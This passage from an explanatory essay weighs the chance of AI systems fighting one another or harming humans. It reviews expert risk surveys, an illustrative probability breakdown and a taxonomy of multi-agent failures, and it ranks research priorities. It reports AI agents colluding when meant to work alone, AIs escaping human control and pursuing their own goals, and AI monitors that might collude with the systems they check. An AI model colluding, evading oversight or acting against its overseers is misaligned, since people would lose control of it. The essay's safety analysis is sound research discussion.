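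| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Catastrophe from multi-agent risks | 2025 to 2030 | Between 5% and 10% with practical countermeasures |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

The panel gave 9% for a period in which the tournaments gave at most 0.35%. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. One of the tournaments required 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was 1 million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or equally serious damage to things like democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the study, told the experts to go by the most severe harm when a risk could do several types. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for every person on Earth, so a bad enough computer failure could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

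The results also depend on which experts were asked. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Panel members rated only the risks they knew well, which makes their answers better informed, but people who chose to study a danger were probably already worried about it. The panel's figures are averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot, whereas the 5% from AI Impacts is a median.

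The panel answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, then saw the other experts' answers and reasons and could revise their own. Seeing each other's reasons should have cleared up some misunderstandings, but the experts still disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level. They finished before the incidents of 2026, so a panel answering the same questions today might give higher figures.

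The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe if no new countermeasures are introduced. Those chances total at least 180%, but they shouldn't be added together because one event can fall under several headings. If an AI pursuing its own goals shut down a country's power grid, for example, that could count as misalignment, a dangerous capability and a cyberattack.

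Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying that the listed harms aren't certain to happen but are what experts "think are worth paying attention to now".

### Whether the panel rated AI conflict as a remote risk

"Multi-agent risks" is the closest of the 24 risks to AI-to-AI conflict. Saeri and colleagues defined these as the dangers of AI systems interacting, including conflict, collusion, failures that spread from one system to another, and new security weaknesses. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and multi-agent risks were not among the five that stayed above 10%. The figure for multi-agent risks must therefore be between 5% and 10%, within about 4 points of the 9% for AI pursuing its own goals.

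The panel therefore didn't consider trouble between AI systems much less likely than ordinary misalignment. That is weak evidence about war, though, because nobody knows how much of the figure comes from conflict rather than, say, a financial crash caused by trading programs.

Saeri and colleagues published five expert comments under this heading, and none describes AI systems fighting one another, which suggests that most of the experts weren't thinking of war. One expected people to lose track of millions of agents that society depended on too heavily to switch off. Another was less worried about a sudden takeover by one very capable AI than about many agents coordinating faster than people could follow. A third thought that multi-agent systems mostly made other risks worse, and that better transparency and controls would deal with much of the problem. The comment closest to describing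 a conflict appears under another risk, from an expert who feared that several systems with conflicting goals could together produce results nobody had intended.

When IT Brew asked Grace how humanity might die out, she described AI agents with their own goals acquiring resources and eventually coming into conflict with humans. She didn't describe a war between AIs either. She called the 5% figure "totally bad news". According to the article, some people who work in IT find such questions less productive than ones about more immediate problems.

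### A high estimate and a sceptic's answer

Hubinger's probability estimate for a single decade is more than three times the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimate for the whole century. A sceptic could answer that he works on preventing this outcome, so he was probably worried before he looked at any particular evidence, and that good forecasters tend to be less alarmed than specialists. The sceptic could also point out that, to cause extinction, a misbehaving AI would have to kill people on every continent and on remote islands, and that, as Soares accepts, it would first need to be able to run its own power stations and factories.

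These are good reasons to lower the estimate, but not to replace it with the tournament's. The tournament's results came out in 2023, and Hubinger has since seen what far more capable models do. It will also be almost impossible to tell which estimate was more accurate. If humanity is still here in ten years, a forecast of 10% will look no worse than one of 1%, because survival was the more likely outcome under both.

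### Why the combined scenario rates lower

Without a survey, the obvious way to estimate the chance of an AI war that devastates humanity is to split it into steps and multiply their probabilities. In the table below, each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems get beyond human control | 0.1 | 0.1 |
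| Several of them have comparable power | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| They fight instead of settling | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The fighting does humans grave harm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All of the above | 0.0048 (about 0.5%) | 0.0336 (about 3.4%) |

The result is lower than the chance of losing control because a war of this kind is only one of the things that could follow. In the lower case, a 10% chance that AI systems get beyond human control divides up like this:

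- 7% for a single dominant AI
- 2.4% for several AIs that settle their differences
- 0.6% for several AIs that fight

The figure then falls from 0.6% to about 0.5% because some of the wars would spare people. The scenarios without a war could be just as bad for humans. A single AI could destroy humans the way Hawking's engineer floods the anthill, or several AIs could divide everything people need among themselves.

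Disagreements about the middle of the table mostly repeat earlier disputes. Someone who expects one AI to pull ahead quickly, as Soares does, will choose 0.3 or less for comparable power, while someone who expects billions of agents, as Christiano does, might choose 0.7 or more. The number of agents doesn't settle this, because a billion copies of a model with the same goal would count as one side. The bargaining model suggests a low chance of fighting because both sides lose by it, but private information, shifts in power and hasty commitments could raise that chance.

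However, people disagree most about whether AI will get beyond human control at all. If the probability of that is 1%, the lower estimate falls to about 0.05%, and if it is 50%, the higher estimate rises to almost 17%. Whether the scenario counts as unlikely therefore depends more on that probability than on anything specific to AI wars.

Multiplying many guesses also tends to exaggerate any bias in them. If someone sets three of the probabilities a third too low, the answer will be less than a third of what it should be. The method can also leave out other ways to reach the same result. One important omission here is a war in which AI systems fight because humans tell them to. Such a war doesn't require AI to get beyond human control, so the 0.1 doesn't apply. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there is a 5% chance of a major war between countries whose AI systems do most of the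 fighting, and a 50% chance that such a war does humans grave harm. The chance of both is 2.5%, about five times the answer in the lower case.

The ant comparison fits a war fought on human orders less well, at least for the people giving the orders, because their own side's AI is supposed to protect them. If both armies disregarded the welfare of people in a third country, it might make little difference to those people whether the generals were human.

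The scenario deserves attention even if its probability is only 0.5%. If "grave harm" meant the death of one person in ten, a 0.5% chance of it would amount to about 4 million deaths on average. Societies spend a lot to prevent much smaller disasters. How much they should spend on this one also depends on whether research could make it less likely.

### Three ways for groups of AI agents to fail

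The best-known account of what such research would cover is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Hammond and colleagues wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. They sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but still fail to cooperate. For example, two self-driving cars that both want to avoid a crash could swerve into each other because they follow different conventions.
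- *Conflict* happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues include military uses of AI, blackmail, and social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. For example, companies' pricing programs might learn to keep prices high together.

A war between two AI systems is a case of conflict. An alliance of AI systems against humans is closer to collusion, and so was the cooperation in July 2026 among OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone. How well AI agents cooperate is therefore a bad measure of their safety on its own.

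Hammond and colleagues add seven factors that can make these failures more likely:

- Information asymmetries: agents know different things and may deceive one another. This includes the private information that can lead to war in Fearon's model.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make promises that others believe, or they make threats that they can't take back.
- Selection pressures: training or competition rewards bad behaviour, as when companies keep whichever agent is most ruthless.
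- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in how they are connected, changes the behaviour of the whole group. If many agents are copies of one model, they may all fail in the same way at once.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents keep adapting to one another until the situation gets out of hand. For example, one trading program sells because prices are falling, which makes prices fall further and causes other programs to sell.
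- Emergent agency: a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has alone.
- Multi-agent security: agents attack in swarms, or an attacker who takes over one agent uses it to reach others.

Several of these could start a conflict even if no agent decided that fighting was worth it. For example, destabilising dynamics could lead two defence systems to react to each other's precautions until one of them fired. An estimate of the chance of war based only on the bargaining model would leave out such conflicts and might be too low.

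The taxonomy has no separate category for harm to bystanders. A war that ruined the world's farmland and one that damaged only the two sides' servers would both count as conflict. That makes sense for people who want to prevent any fighting, but it means a researcher could work on conflict for years without asking how much weight AI systems give to the humans around them.

### Whether there is a research programme

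Hammond and colleagues think people have "systematically underappreciated and understudied" multi-agent risks for two reasons. When they wrote, few groups of advanced agents were in use, and most of those were tightly controlled, for example in automated warehouses. Researchers also hadn't solved the simpler problem of making a single agent safe. The first reason is much weaker now that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents have organized themselves on a message board.

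Work on multi-agent risks in general does meet the usual standards for a research programme. The 2025 report sets out an agenda, with research directions for every failure and risk factor. Researchers in the field include many of the report's 44 authors, who came from universities, charities and companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds the work, as does Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy whose grants for research on trustworthy AI cover multi-agent risks.

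Researchers can test many of these questions empirically. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing whether models that seem safe alone become better at manipulation or at getting around safeguards when they work in groups. They also recommend large simulations of how agents change under competition, followed by studies of whether agents in real deployments change in the same ways. Researchers could do most of this work with existing agents.

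The field is fairly small, and the same people often work in different parts of it. Clifton, Kulveit and Conitzer, whose work on war, gradual disempowerment and ants is discussed above, all contributed to the report on multi-agent risks. Agreement between their papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between researchers who had never met, though this overlap doesn't make their arguments worse.

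Far fewer people study conflict between superintelligences. The clearest example is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's research agenda on the subject. These researchers rely mostly on game theory because they have no superintelligence to test. They can prove that a certain kind of commitment would prevent a war between agents of a certain kind, but they can't yet find out whether real systems will be agents of that kind.

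The scenario in which humans are bystanders has received even less research. No agenda described here treats it as a central question, although it would be affected by anything that makes conflict between AI systems less likely or makes AI systems care more about people.

### How researchers rank the work

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which kinds of technical work on AI safety and security deserve more money. They point out that earlier overviews of the field, such as the 2025 Singapore Consensus on research priorities, describe the options without ranking them. Their own list has 105 areas. Respondents rated areas they knew on two scales from 1 to 5:

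- *Importance* is how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability* is how strongly they agreed that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying an area's two average scores gives its "promise", which can be at most 25. Oversight and monitoring of agents based on language models, for example, scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7.

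Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30, according to the summary in *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. This is surprisingly high for a subject that people describe as neglected, and it suggests that experts don't consider it a distraction. IAPS recommends funding multi-agent measurement, oversight and monitoring immediately.

But the ranking is based on very few answers. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and heard back from 53, or about 10%, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey. They collected 546 assessments, about five for each area. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow. One more respondent with a different view could have moved an area many places. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say the results show little more than a direction.

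The survey also gives little information about wars between superintelligences. An area could score 5 for importance by preventing accidents between delivery drones that would kill 100 people, a tiny harm compared with such a war. The definition of tractability lowers the score of any research on systems that don't exist yet, because nobody could show measurable progress on them within two years. An area with an importance of 5 and a tractability of 2 would have a promise score of 10, compared with 16 for an area that scored 4 on both.

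O'Brien and colleagues still recommend pursuing some areas with low tractability. Eight areas scored high for importance but low for tractability, including protecting models against theft and understanding how models reason internally. For security work of this kind, they suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years. Such programmes are sensible where more money and time would help. They might not help with conflict between superintelligences, where the main obstacle is that there is nothing to experiment on.

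### Why nearer problems usually come first

The best reason to concentrate on nearer problems is probably that researchers can test their ideas about them. If they are wrong about how current agents collude, they can find out by experiment within weeks, whereas a mistake about how superintelligences bargain might go unnoticed for decades. They can use mathematics to find errors in their reasoning, but not to check their assumptions about what the AIs would want. Research on current agents has a similar weakness if superintelligences turn out to be very different, but it at least makes current agents safer.

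Another reason is that alignment would help with many dangers at once. In the table of illustrative numbers, the chance that AI systems get beyond human control is 0.1. If better alignment halved that to 0.05, the chance of a devastating AI war would also halve, and so would the chance of every other disaster that begins with AI getting beyond human control. If research on bargaining instead halved the chance of fighting, from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a devastating war would fall by the same amount, about a quarter of a percentage point. But AI systems would still be beyond human control 10% of the time, and some of the prevented wars would be replaced by deals that left humans with nothing.

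This argument is convincing for AI systems that act on their own goals, but it doesn't apply to those that fight on human orders. Hammond and colleagues, like the Center on Long-Term Risk, point out that aligned AI systems can still come into conflict because the people they serve may have different interests. If two countries claimed the same strait, each government's aligned AI would press that government's claim. Better alignment might even make governments more willing to let AI run their forces.

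If governments let AI systems decide whether to call off such a war, research on how those systems bargain, and on when they should have to wait for a human, would be useful however well aligned they were. Otherwise, people who put alignment first could fairly reply that humans could still call off the war, and that diplomats and political scientists already work on preventing wars between countries.

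Some multi-agent research also helps make a single AI safe. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI, including Drexler's, depend on other AIs that check its work and don't collude with it. Hammond and colleagues observe that such plans are multi-agent systems even when the people proposing them don't describe them that way. Money spent on understanding collusion therefore partly supports alignment too.

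One member of Saeri and colleagues' panel expected people to neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes. The expert thought interactions between AI agents could be a major cause of that loss. Rules for how agents identify themselves, communicate and make binding agreements will be much easier to change before millions of companies depend on them. The same rules could later affect whether more capable systems fight and whether people can understand the deals those systems make.

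The arguments for nearer problems therefore justify spending most of the money on alignment and on agents that people can test, but not excluding research on conflict. Paying a few researchers to work on theory, or running experiments with competing agents and simulated bystanders, would cost little compared with training a frontier model.
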